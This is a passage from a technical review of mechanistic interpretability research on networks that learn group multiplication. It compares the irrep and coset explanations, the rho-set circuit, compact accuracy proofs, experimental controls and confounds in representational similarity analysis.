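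Whether the embeddings "store matrices" is partly a question of coordinates, since the facts about a are the entries of a matrix for a. The two explanations disagree substantively about the ReLU layer. A network that multiplied permutation matrices to determine whether ab sends 1 to 5 would compute five products, one for each object that b could send 1 to, and add them. The neuron described above compares two numbers without computing any of those products.

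Stander and colleagues also argue that the two accounts cannot be equivalent, because there are far more subgroups than irreps. Permutations of 12 objects have 77 irreps and more than 10 billion subgroups. Some subgroups also fit several irreps. For example, the 12 permutations in S5 that keep objects 4 and 5 together as a pair form a subgroup. The function that is 1 on this subgroup and 0 elsewhere has about half of its variation in the standard irrep and about half in a five-dimensional one. When a subgroup fits several irreps, they found that circuits based on it could use any one of them and behave the same way. They conclude that the irrep has no real connection to what the circuit does.

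That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that each trained circuit used only one irrep, since functions that are constant on the cosets of such a subgroup can mix irreps freely. Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain this.

### Choosing between two mechanisms

Both teams used the same symmetry and architecture, and largely the same measurements. Stander and colleagues write that the evidence in the weights and logits "did not uniquely determine a single circuit". Both mechanisms predict that the logits correlate with the standard character, so finding that correlation could not show which mechanism the network uses.

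Stander and colleagues reviewed twelve interpretability papers and describe the usual process in five steps: choose a set of inputs, find the part of the network that matters, show that it accounts for the performance, propose a mechanism, and test that mechanism by intervening. In their view, Chughtai and colleagues reached the fourth step but could not complete the fifth, because their mechanism was not detailed enough to determine what an intervention should do.

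A result is weak evidence for a mechanism if a rival mechanism would also have produced it. The most informative findings here are therefore those that one of the two accounts does not predict. The matrix multiplication account does not predict that neurons are constant on cosets, and the coset account does not predict that each neuron keeps to a single irrep.

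## Combining the two explanations and proving accuracy

In all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5, each neuron's weights lay in a single irrep and were constant on cosets. They looked for a description of the weights that would predict both properties, and then for a way to prove that the description accounts for a network's accuracy. They call the result a step towards unifying the two earlier explanations, but it covers only about half of their networks.

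### Five vectors that S5 rearranges

The matrices of S3's triangle irrep rotate or reflect the plane, and each one permutes the triangle's three corners. The corners are an example of a rho-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. Every vector belongs to some rho-set, because its images under all the matrices form one. For most vectors in the plane, this set has six members, one for each element of S3. A corner has only three different images because one of the reflections leaves it in place, and small rho-sets like this are the useful ones.

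For the standard irrep of S5, the smallest rho-set has five vectors, formed by subtracting 1/5 from every coordinate of the five unit vectors along the axes of five-dimensional space. The first is b₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5). Each vector's coordinates add up to zero, so all five lie in the four-dimensional space on which the standard irrep acts. Any two meet at the same angle, about 104 degrees, which makes them the four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle's corners. A permutation that sends object 1 to object 3 turns b₁ into b₃.

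This connects irreps to cosets. The vector ρ(g)b₁ depends only on where g sends object 1, so any function of it is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place.

Wu and colleagues recovered such sets directly from trained weights. They found the four corners of a tetrahedron in networks trained on S4, the permutations of four objects, and the twelve corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on A5, the even permutations of five objects.

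### How the neurons fit together

In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, each neuron has its own pair of vectors b and b′ from the rho-set, and all the neurons share one further vector, a. Up to scaling, a neuron's weights are:

- L(x) = bᵀρ(x)a for the left input x,
- R(y) = −aᵀρ(y)b′ for the right input y,
- −bᵀρ(z)b′ for the logit of candidate z.

A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so five vectors need 25 neurons. Trained networks often divide the work for one pair among several neurons.

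For example, let a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), b = b₅ and b′ = b₁. Then L(x) is the coordinate of a for the object that x sends to 5, and R(y) is minus the coordinate for the object that y sends 1 to. These are the values in the earlier table for the neuron that tracks "1 goes to 5". Its output weight is −4/5 for candidates that send 1 to 5 and 1/5 for all others. Each neuron is therefore a coset neuron of the kind Stander and colleagues found. The new information is that the neurons share the same a and that every pair (b, b′) is present with equal weight.

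Those two facts make the circuit bi-equivariant, the property that the task's symmetry requires of a fully symmetric network. Adding up all the neurons gives

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs (b, b′). Now define c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. The matrices only rearrange the rho-set, so as b and b′ run through every pair, c and c′ do too. The matrices are also rotations and reflections, so the transpose of ρ(x) is ρ(x⁻¹). The input to the ReLU therefore becomes aᵀc − aᵀc′. For the output weight, substitute b = ρ(x)c and b′ = ρ(y⁻¹)c′:

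bᵀρ(z)b′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹)ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)c′ = cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′.

The whole sum is now

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ · ReLU(aᵀ(c − c′)).

The inputs and the candidate appear only in the combination u = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which equals the identity when z is the correct answer.

For the five vectors, the formula becomes simple enough to show why the correct answer wins. Write a(j) for the jth coordinate of a. The logit is then

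F(u) = K − Σ ReLU(a(u(j)) − a(j)),

where the sum runs over the five objects j and K is a constant. If u is the identity, every difference is zero and the score is K. For any other u, the differences still add up to zero, because u only reorders the coordinates. If the coordinates of a are all different, the differences cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and the score falls below K. A single ReLU neuron misses about half of the cases it should rule out, but in a complete circuit some other neuron always catches the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for this irrep and others of the same type, the correct answer has the highest score whatever a is.

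With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the score is 8 minus the total distance that u moves five objects in a row. The correct answer scores 8, a swap of two neighbours scores 6, and a swap of the first and last objects scores 0. The standard character gives all these swaps the same value, and over S5 it explains only 53 per cent of the variance in these scores. A network could therefore follow the rho-set circuit exactly and still match Chughtai and colleagues' formula poorly. This may partly explain why the match between logits and characters varied so much among their networks.

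The sign irrep is an exception because two neurons and an output bias are enough to compute its contribution without going through every pair.

Wu and colleagues found the circuit by examining which combination of an irrep's entries each neuron uses. For the standard irrep, the coefficients of this combination form a 4-by-4 matrix. Each neuron's matrix was close to rank one, meaning a product of two vectors. One vector was nearly the same in every neuron, and the other vectors fell into tight clusters whose centres formed a rho-set. The squaring neurons in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* have the same rank-one form, but the theorem does not establish that their vectors form small rho-sets.

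### Why one property was not enough

A function that lies in a single irrep need not be constant on cosets. For example, the standard character equals 4 at the identity and is smaller everywhere else, so it cannot be constant on any subgroup with more than one element.

A function can also be constant on cosets without being confined to one irrep. For example, the function that marks the permutations keeping objects 4 and 5 together has its variation split between two irreps.

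A function with both properties has a much more specific form. Suppose that f lies in the standard irrep of S5 and is constant on the left cosets of H, the subgroup that leaves object 1 in place. The first property means that f(g) is the trace of ρ(g)A for exactly one 4-by-4 matrix A. The second means that replacing g by gh changes nothing for any h in H, so ρ(h)A = A. Every column of A is therefore a vector that H leaves in place. The only such vectors in this four-dimensional space are multiples of b₁, so A = b₁aᵀ for some vector a, and

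f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b₁.

This is the rho-set form. Conversely, any function of this form lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets. So for these subgroups, a neuron's weights have the rho-set form exactly when they have both properties.

Wu and colleagues state the equivalence for all subgroups, but their proof assumes that the irrep appears only once when the group acts on the cosets, and the equivalence can fail otherwise. One counterexample is the function that adds 1 if a permutation sends 3 to 3, adds 2 if it sends 4 to 5, and then subtracts the average over all permutations. This function lies in the standard irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the two-element subgroup that swaps 1 and 2, but its matrix A is not a product of two vectors. The finding that trained neurons have nearly rank-one matrices is therefore separate evidence, since it does not follow from the two earlier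 observations for every subgroup.

The measurements behind the two earlier explanations are compatible, although *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the proposed mechanisms as "mutually inconsistent". (Jaburi also co-wrote the rho-set work.) In the rho-set circuit, each neuron compares two numbers, as Stander and colleagues argued, and no neuron multiplies two matrices. The matrix product ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) appears only in the sum over all neurons. Chughtai and colleagues were right that irreps organise the computation, but the ReLU layer does not perform the multiplication they proposed.

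### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can fit every measurement made so far and still leave out something the network needs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate, which is a stricter test. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but never higher than the true accuracy.

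Two such programs need no explanation of the network. One always returns 0 per cent, a lower bound that holds for any network but guarantees nothing. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A compact proof guarantees some accuracy with less computation than trying every input.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are almost 17 million possible inputs. The networks choose the answer by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. Proofs that used more of this mechanism were shorter, but they guaranteed less:

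| How the proof works | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism (best method) | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guaranteed accuracy falls because the real weights never match the explanation exactly, and the proof must allow for the worst effect the unexplained remainder could have. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to give better bounds.

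For S5, Wu and colleagues' proof has four steps:

1. **Build an idealised network.** The explanation assigns each neuron an irrep, a rho-set and the vectors a, b and b′. The program checks that the sets really are rho-sets and that the neurons meet the conditions for bi-equivariance, then calculates ideal weights from the formulas.
2. **Find the idealised network's margin.** The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. Because the idealised network is bi-equivariant, the margin is the same for every input pair, so the program needs to run the network only once.
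3. **Bound its distance from the real network.** For each input pair, the program calculates the most that the differences between the two networks could reduce the margin.
4. **Count the safe inputs.** If the margin is larger than this possible reduction, the real network must give the correct answer. The share of input pairs that pass is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the margin is 3. If the differences can lower the correct logit by at most 1 and raise any wrong logit by at most 1.5, the correct answer still leads by at least 0.5, so the input is safe. If they could instead raise a wrong logit by 2.5, the proof would not count the input, even if the real network answers it correctly.

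Trying every input means adding up the contributions of 128 neurons to each of 1,728,000 logits, which takes about 221 million multiplications. Finding the idealised network's margin would take just as many without symmetry, but symmetry lets the program calculate only the 120 logits for one input pair.

The third step still covers all 14,400 input pairs, but it saves time by bounding the error in all 120 logits at once instead of computing each logit separately. For each pair, the program compares the 128 hidden activations of the real and idealised networks. It multiplies the overall size of the difference by the size of the largest set of output weights, then adds an allowance for the differences in the output weights and bias. The work in this step grows with the square of the group's size, compared with the cube for trying every input. The resulting bound is looser because the calculation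 assumes that the differences in the neurons combine to produce the largest possible error.

### Results on 100 networks

The rho-set proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The average bound was 50.4 per cent, with about half the networks having bounds close to 100 per cent and about half having bounds of zero. The networks' actual accuracy averaged 100 per cent.

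The time saved has no practical value here, since testing an S5 network completely takes only about two seconds. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time spent searching for the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the clustering step several times for each network and kept the result with the best bound. This is valid because no explanation can raise the bound above the true accuracy, but the comparison then measures how well the explanation compresses the network, not the total time needed to verify it.

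Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted the rho-set description, with an average bound of 91.7 per cent. When they replaced these networks' trained weights with the ideal ones, the loss fell in every case, so the departures from the formula were not helping to reduce it.

The other 45 networks differed from the description in one or both of two ways. In some, the neurons did not all have the same vector a. Changing the inputs moves each neuron's role to another neuron, so if their vectors differ, the logits no longer depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. They still had some structure, because their a vectors all lay in a single plane, but Wu and colleagues could not fully explain how they worked.

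In other networks, some of the pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. If we delete the neuron for "1 goes to 5" from the circuit with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), for example, the logits depend on the particular inputs. The deletion changes them considerably when x and y both send 1 to 5, because the neuron would have received an input of 8, but has no effect when the product xy sends 1 to 5, because the neuron would have been silent. Wu and colleagues speculate that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, as one can estimate an integral from a limited number of points.

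Missing pairs were more common in other groups. The description fitted 52 per cent of the networks trained on S4 but only 22 per cent of those trained on A5, where the icosahedron's twelve corners make 144 pairs. Wu and colleagues obtained useful bounds on accuracy for some networks on both groups, but could not obtain meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on how confident a network is as well as on which answer it ranks first.

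### The earlier interventions, repeated

Stander and colleagues write that they became confident in the coset mechanism only after their interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. These networks cannot be using the coset circuit, because the group has no suitable subgroups. If the interventions were specific to that circuit, at least some of them should have had different effects on these networks.

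| Change to the network | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 | Accuracy, S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 0.0711 | 99.99% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 99.69% | 0.0663 | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 | 100% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 | 88% |
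| Add noise with mean −1 | 83.17% | 0.780 | 98% |

The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but each change had its effect in the same direction. Swapping the embeddings ruins the answers even though a + b = b + a, because the network has learned a different code for each input.

The improvement from the absolute value can also be explained without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2. In a rho-set circuit, the t/2 terms cancel when we add up the neurons, so only the |t|/2 terms affect the answer. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the logits. Doubling the logits of an accurate network roughly squares a very small loss, which is enough to reduce the S5 networks' loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹¹.

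A defender of the coset explanation could reply that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, as McCracken and colleagues argue. That would explain the similar results, but then the interventions could not distinguish exact from approximate cosets. Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions' success is only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although their failure could have been strong evidence against it.

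### What a bound of zero shows

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based only on cosets, but its lower bound on accuracy was 0 per cent for every network. Its idealised network replaces each neuron's input weights with their averages over cosets. The coset explanation specifies only when a neuron's two inputs cancel, not how strongly the neuron fires otherwise or exactly how the output weights should vary between candidates, so the proof had to assume the worst case for both. The idealised networks had a positive margin, but it was much smaller than how far they could be from the real networks. Because Stander and colleagues do not discuss the output bias, Wu and colleagues trained further networks without one, but the bound was still zero.

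A bound of zero could mean that the coset explanation is false, that it is incomplete or that the calculation was too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. But the result is better evidence that the explanation is incomplete. The networks do contain coset neurons, and the rho-set proof used the same kind of distance calculation and succeeded on many networks once it included the missing details.

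Gross and colleagues give an example in which worst-case assumptions alone make a bound vacuous. In their transformers, the matrix that controls attention is a product of several others, and a single pattern describes it almost perfectly. They got useful bounds by simplifying the whole product. When they instead simplified each factor separately, they had to assume that the small errors reinforced one another, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

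A tight bound is much more informative because it proves that the real network's weights are so close to those of a fully understood network that the differences cannot change the answers. For the 45 S5 networks with bounds above 95 per cent, this proof covers almost every input, which no set of interventions on selected neurons could do.

Larger networks have more layers in which errors can accumulate, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending compact proofs to these networks as an open problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs automatically. The method uses a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of several layers into one shared list of features. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual feed-forward layers, but the bound for the whole model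 was too loose to guarantee anything.

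## Controls that let a test decide between explanations

Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on addition modulo 53, where the coset explanation had to be false, as a control. A control is a case where researchers already know what a test should find, so they can check whether the test's result counts as evidence.

In *Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026), Brook Stefanou built an experiment around such controls to test whether networks combine group elements through irreducible representations, as Chughtai and colleagues argued, or by tracking cosets, as Stander and colleagues argued. The experiment does not settle the question, partly because it lacked some controls.

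### Calibrating on a known answer

Stefanou first tried the measurements on addition modulo 113, where Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the mechanism. A one-layer transformer grokked the task after about 15,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached a test accuracy of 99.77 per cent.

The first measurement was the share of the embedding's energy (its squared size) in each irrep. Of the 56 possible frequencies, three held 94.0 per cent of the energy, each at 14 to 23 times the chance level. Removing any one of them raised the test loss by at least 9.0, while removing any other frequency raised it by at most 0.047. With only those three, the network was still 97.4 per cent accurate. Earlier in training, when the network had only memorised its examples, the energy was spread almost evenly. The measurement therefore correctly distinguished memorisation from the later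 solution, which relied on three frequencies.

In the second measurement, the textbook formula, a sum of cosines in a + b − c, explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the logits. Stefanou had predicted more than 90 per cent, and Nanda and colleagues had found 95 per cent in their network. However, 98.3 per cent of the variance depended only on a + b and c, so the network was adding the numbers but differed from the formula in how it compared the sum with each candidate answer. The variance that the formula did not explain came mainly from waves in a + b + c and higher-order terms, all from the same three frequencies. Waves in a + b + c break the task symmetry, because adding 1 to both a and c leaves a + b − c unchanged but raises a + b + c by 2.

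Without this calibration, a fit of 55 per cent on a less familiar group could have looked like evidence against the irrep explanation. But the calibration could not show whether the measurements would detect cosets, because 113 is prime, so the group has no nontrivial proper subgroups.

### Planted signals and random partitions

To cover such cases, Stefanou ran the measurements on artificial data with known contents:

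| Planted signal | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A signal in a single irrep | All the energy in that irrep |
| Logits that follow the formula exactly | 100 per cent of the variance explained |
| Coset membership | A coset signal above both controls |
| Irrep features only | No coset signal beyond the irreps |

The measurements passed all four tests. The last is a false signal, because a simple search for cosets would respond to it.

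That search used a linear probe to predict, from the 64 numbers that the transformer passes between its layers, which coset contained the product ab. High accuracy could mean that the network tracks cosets, but there are two simpler explanations.

One explanation for a linear probe's success is that 64 dimensions are enough to separate almost any classes. Suppose a group has 104 elements and each possible product has its own point in a 64-dimensional space, in a position unrelated to the group. A linear probe could then perfectly separate the two classes in more than 99 per cent of the ways to split the products in two. Stefanou therefore trained the same probe on random partitions to measure how well it did when the classes had no meaning.

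Ablations need a similar comparison. Stander and colleagues deleted every neuron in their S5 networks with a coset score of at least 0.00001, where 0 is a perfect match. The median network had 24 such neurons out of 128, and median accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Deleting the same number of neurons at random from each network would show how much of the unchanged accuracy is due to spare capacity.

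The other simple explanation is that the probe works out the coset from irreps the network already uses. To control for this, Stefanou built a reference classifier from the matrix entries of each network's key irreps and subtracted its accuracy from the probe's. Using only the key irreps matters because all the irreps together can reproduce any function on the group, including coset membership.

### Two groups with the same characters

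Both explanations predict that the logits correlate with characters. To control for this correlation, Stefanou compared two groups with the same character table, which lists the value of every irrep's character on every conjugacy class. Any measurement that depends only on characters must give the same result for both groups.

The smallest groups like this are the group of eight symmetries of a square and the quaternion group, whose eight elements are ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, with i² = j² = k² = −1. Each has four one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep, whose character is 2 at the identity, −2 at one other element and 0 at the remaining six. The groups differ in how many elements give the identity when squared, which is six for the square's symmetries and two (1 and −1) for the quaternion group.

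This affects the matrices. We can write the square's two-dimensional irrep with real numbers, but the quaternion group's needs complex ones, and mathematicians call it quaternionic. The Frobenius–Schur indicator, which is the average of χ(g²) over the group, distinguishes the two types:

- for the square, (6 × 2 + 2 × (−2))/8 = 1, so the irrep is real;
- for the quaternions, (2 × 2 + 6 × (−2))/8 = −1, so the irrep is quaternionic.

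Stefanou used a larger pair, the dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104. The dihedral group contains the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The dicyclic group also has 52 rotations, but each of its other 52 elements squares to a half-turn, whereas a reflection squares to the identity. Both groups have four one-dimensional and 25 two-dimensional irreps, with the same characters.

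The groups differ in their subgroups and in the type of some irreducible representations (irreps). Stefanou reasoned that a network that tracks cosets should be sensitive to the subgroups, while one that multiplies matrices should be sensitive to the type of irrep.

### What the comparison found

The clearest difference was that the dihedral networks learned more easily than the dicyclic ones. They generalised in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 epochs on average, while the dicyclic networks generalised in 29 of 38, after about 40,000. Six of the nine failed dicyclic runs only memorised the training data, while all three failed dihedral runs reached a test accuracy of at least 94 per cent.

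The success counts alone are weak evidence, since a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. But a larger version of the experiment had 129 successes against 112, out of 138 runs each, a difference that would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The difference in speed also appeared in a fully connected network, where all six runs per group generalised, after about 5,600 epochs for the dihedral group and 16,100 for the dicyclic. The difference in speed may depend on network size, since the two groups took about equally long in a small trial with transformers four times as wide.

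Characters cannot explain this difference in training time because they are the same for both groups. But neither the irrep account nor the coset account predicts training time, so the result does not favour either.

The coset probe detected nothing beyond the irreps. It often reached 100 per cent accuracy, but so did the irrep reference. The probe's accuracy averaged 5.5 percentage points below the reference for the dihedral group and 4.4 points below for the dicyclic group, across seven subgroups and the 27 pairs of runs in which both groups generalised. The result was less clear for the fully connected networks, where the dihedral average was 5 points above the reference and one subgroup was 55 points above.

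The last measurement compared two fits to the logits. One used every entry of the matrices ρ(abc⁻¹), and the other used only their traces (the characters). Stefanou expected the gap between the fits to show whether the network used real or quaternionic matrices. The full matrices explained an extra 7.4 per cent of the variance for the dihedral group and 5.5 per cent for the dicyclic, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.25).

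The enlarged experiment, with 105 matched pairs, found a difference (averages of 6.3 and 3.8 per cent, p = 0.002) that the original, with 27 pairs, had not. Stefanou had called the original result "a real null, not an underpowered one", but if the true difference is that large, an experiment with 27 pairs would detect it less than half the time. Planting a difference of known size in the data would have shown this in advance.

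### What the matrix gap measures

A more basic problem with the gap is that a network can multiply matrices perfectly and still have a gap of zero. The matrix algorithm scores each candidate by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), so the other entries explain nothing beyond what the trace explains.

The gap is zero for every fully symmetric network. The logit of c in such a network is F(a⁻¹cb⁻¹), while the features in the fit depend on v = abc⁻¹. Substituting c = v⁻¹ab gives a⁻¹cb⁻¹ = a⁻¹v⁻¹a. For a fixed v, as a runs through the group, this expression equals each conjugate of v⁻¹ (each element of the form g⁻¹v⁻¹g) equally often. The best prediction of the logit from v is therefore the same for v and all its conjugates. Within an irrep, only multiples of the character have that property, so the full matrices cannot improve on the trace.

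A positive gap therefore measures one way a network departs from the task symmetry, not whether it multiplies matrices. Neither the null result at 27 pairs nor the later significant result settles the original question. Stefanou took the zero gap on addition modulo 113 as a successful check, but the gap would be zero for any network on a commutative group. Running the test on the matrix algorithm's own logits for the dihedral group would have been a better check.

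The coefficient matrices of individual neurons might seem to show the type of irrep more clearly. In preliminary work for *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), an earlier version of their rho-set paper, Wu and colleagues found that these matrices had a rank of about one for real irreps, two for complex ones and four for quaternionic ones. They wrote each irrep with real numbers, which doubles the dimension of complex and quaternionic irreps.

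Finding a rank of four would not help with the dicyclic group. When we write a two-dimensional quaternionic irrep with real 4-by-4 matrices, every weighted sum of those matrices behaves like a single quaternion. Every nonzero quaternion has an inverse, so the sum has rank four even if the weights are random. Rank four is informative only for larger quaternionic irreps, where a higher rank is possible.

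### Which irreps are quaternionic

Stefanou describes the dicyclic group's 25 two-dimensional irreps as quaternionic, but only 13 of them are. We can verify this by numbering the irreps so that irrep k maps the group's smallest rotation to k/52 of a full turn. Irrep k then maps the half-turn to k half-turns, which is the identity matrix if k is even and minus the identity if k is odd. The quaternionic irreps are the 13 with odd k.

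In the Frobenius–Schur indicator, the squares of the rotations contribute zero in total. The 52 non-rotations all square to the half-turn, whose character is 2 for even k and −2 for odd k. The indicator is therefore 52 × 2/104 = 1 for the 12 irreps with even k, which are real, and −1 for the 13 with odd k, which are quaternionic. In the dihedral group, the 52 non-rotations square to the identity instead, so all 25 irreps are real.

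Even irreps can weaken the comparison between the two groups because their matrices are the same in both. They map the half-turn to the identity, which removes the only difference between the groups. An accurate dicyclic network must use at least one odd irrep, because the even and one-dimensional irreps cannot distinguish an element g from g followed by a half-turn. If it also uses even irreps, averaging over all its key irreps dilutes any effect of the quaternionic ones.

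A better design would compare only the odd irreps across the two groups and use the even ones as a control. The enlarged experiment made a related comparison within the dicyclic networks, keeping the group and the training run fixed. In 94 of 105 runs, the embedding's energy concentrated in the quaternionic irreps no earlier than in the real ones, with a median delay of about 10,500 epochs. This links the slow learning to the quaternionic irreps but does not show that they cause it.

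### Which cosets the probe covered

The probe covered only normal subgroups, which correspond between the two groups because Stefanou chose groups with the same character table. An irrep's character equals its dimension exactly at the elements the irrep sends to the identity matrix, so the character table determines which elements these are. They form a normal subgroup, and every normal subgroup is an intersection of such subgroups.

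The differences are among the non-normal subgroups. For example, each of the 52 reflections in the dihedral group forms a two-element subgroup with the identity, and the dicyclic group has no counterpart to these subgroups. For six of the seven normal subgroups in the test, the cosets multiply the same way in both groups. The exception is the subgroup of 13 rotations, whose eight cosets multiply like the symmetries of a square in the dihedral group and like the quaternion group in the dicyclic group.

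In S5, this restriction would limit the probe to the subgroup of even permutations, so it could test only whether the product is odd or even. It would miss facts like "the product sends 1 to 5", which come from the non-normal subgroups that Stander and colleagues' explanation relies on. The restriction is unnecessary because every product belongs to exactly one left coset of any subgroup, normal or not.

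Adding non-normal subgroups would not make the test fair, because the irrep reference removes the signal that known coset neurons produce. The fact "1 goes to 5" is a weighted sum of entries of the standard irrep, plus a constant. An S5 network that tracked such facts would have the standard irrep among its key irreps, so the reference would predict them perfectly and the probe could add nothing. A score of zero is therefore evidence only against a coset signal separate from the key irreps, not against coset tracking. Running the probe on S5 networks with known coset neurons would have exposed this problem.

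Other work does find exact or approximate cosets in dihedral networks. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* extends McCracken and colleagues' earlier finding to transformers. Both results are compatible with the probe's, because a neuron can follow cosets while staying within one irrep, as in the rho-set account.

The dicyclic group allows a sharper test of exact coset tracking. Apart from the identity, the half-turn is its only element that gives the identity when squared. Every subgroup with an even number of elements contains such an element, so it contains the half-turn. Therefore, g and g followed by a half-turn always lie in the same coset of that subgroup.

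The only subgroups with an odd number of elements are the identity alone and the subgroup of 13 rotations. A network that relied entirely on exact cosets would have to use them to separate those pairs, and only irrep 13 carries the necessary information. If a network picked four of the 25 irreps at random, it would include irrep 13 only 16 per cent of the time. Accurate dicyclic networks that lack irrep 13 would therefore be strong evidence against exact coset tracking in this group, though they might still use approximate cosets.

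### When symmetry confounds a comparison of networks

Researchers often compare two networks without proposing a mechanism for either, and a known symmetry can mislead them here too. In representational similarity analysis, they record a network's activations for each stimulus in a set. They then calculate the similarity of every pair of activation vectors, often as a dot product, and arrange the results in a matrix. If two networks have similar matrices, they conclude that the networks encode the stimuli in similar ways. Theiss and colleagues compared XOR networks this way.

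Representational similarity analysis is popular partly because rotating all of a network's activation vectors together leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a symmetry of the stimuli can still change the matrix without affecting what the network can do.

Their simplest example has four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. The first neuron's preferred direction is arbitrary. Two choices give very different results:

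| Preferred directions | Activity for a stimulus at 0° | Activity for a stimulus at 90° | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

A weighted sum of the activities recovers the direction perfectly in both networks, but the first network appears to encode the two stimuli as unrelated, while the second appears to encode them with considerable overlap.

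Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such differences do not affect performance on any task that respects the symmetry, as long as the output layer changes to match. They also prove that the similarity matrix stays the same only if shifting the stimuli rotates or reflects the activations. Reordering the neurons meets this condition, and a group element only reorders the neurons of a complete rho-set circuit, so the confound does not affect such a circuit. For twelve neurons spaced evenly around a clock face, the condition holds for shifts of a whole hour but not of half an hour.

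Adding neurons reduces the problem if they are evenly spaced and have equally broad responses. The similarity of two stimuli 90 degrees apart, scaled so that identical activations score 1, can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, about 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with sixteen. But training can undo this benefit. In a network with 15 neurons, noisy training lined them up in four directions, and a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

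The effect also appeared with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, then estimated the offset of each network's preferred angles. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity of two images 25 degrees apart depended strongly on the size of the offset (correlation 0.76), while the reconstruction error did not (0.03). A standard score for comparing two networks' similarity matrices fell as the difference between their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). Someone relying on that score would conclude that equally good networks had learned different things.

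Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest using a similarity measure that the symmetry cannot change. For a small known group, one could apply every group element to one network's stimuli and keep the best match. In the four-neuron example, rotating the second network's stimuli by 45 degrees makes the two matrices identical. Trying many transformations also raises the best score for unrelated networks, so random codes should go through the same search as a control.

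Another suggestion is to use a pullback metric, which measures the distance between nearby stimuli by how much the network's activations change from one to the other. Using this metric requires knowing the full distribution of the stimuli. Researchers know it for a finite group, where they can list every input, but usually not for photographs or text.

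## Predicting which features training will select

Group theory determines which irreps a network could use, but not which ones it will learn in a particular training run. The first attempt to predict this failed.

### Dimension is a poor guide

Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simple irreps, measuring complexity by dimension. The smallest irreps of S5 that can tell all the permutations apart are two four-dimensional ones, standard and sign-standard. Sign-standard has the same matrices as standard, except that those for odd permutations are multiplied by −1. Chughtai and colleagues predicted that networks would choose arbitrarily between these two and learn no irrep of higher dimension.

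They then trained 50 networks on S5 with different random seeds. Most networks used two key irreps, typically sign and standard, which were the most common overall. Sign-standard and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, all at about the same rate, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Networks therefore did learn higher-dimensional irreps, and their choice between the two four-dimensional irreps, standard and sign-standard, was not arbitrary.

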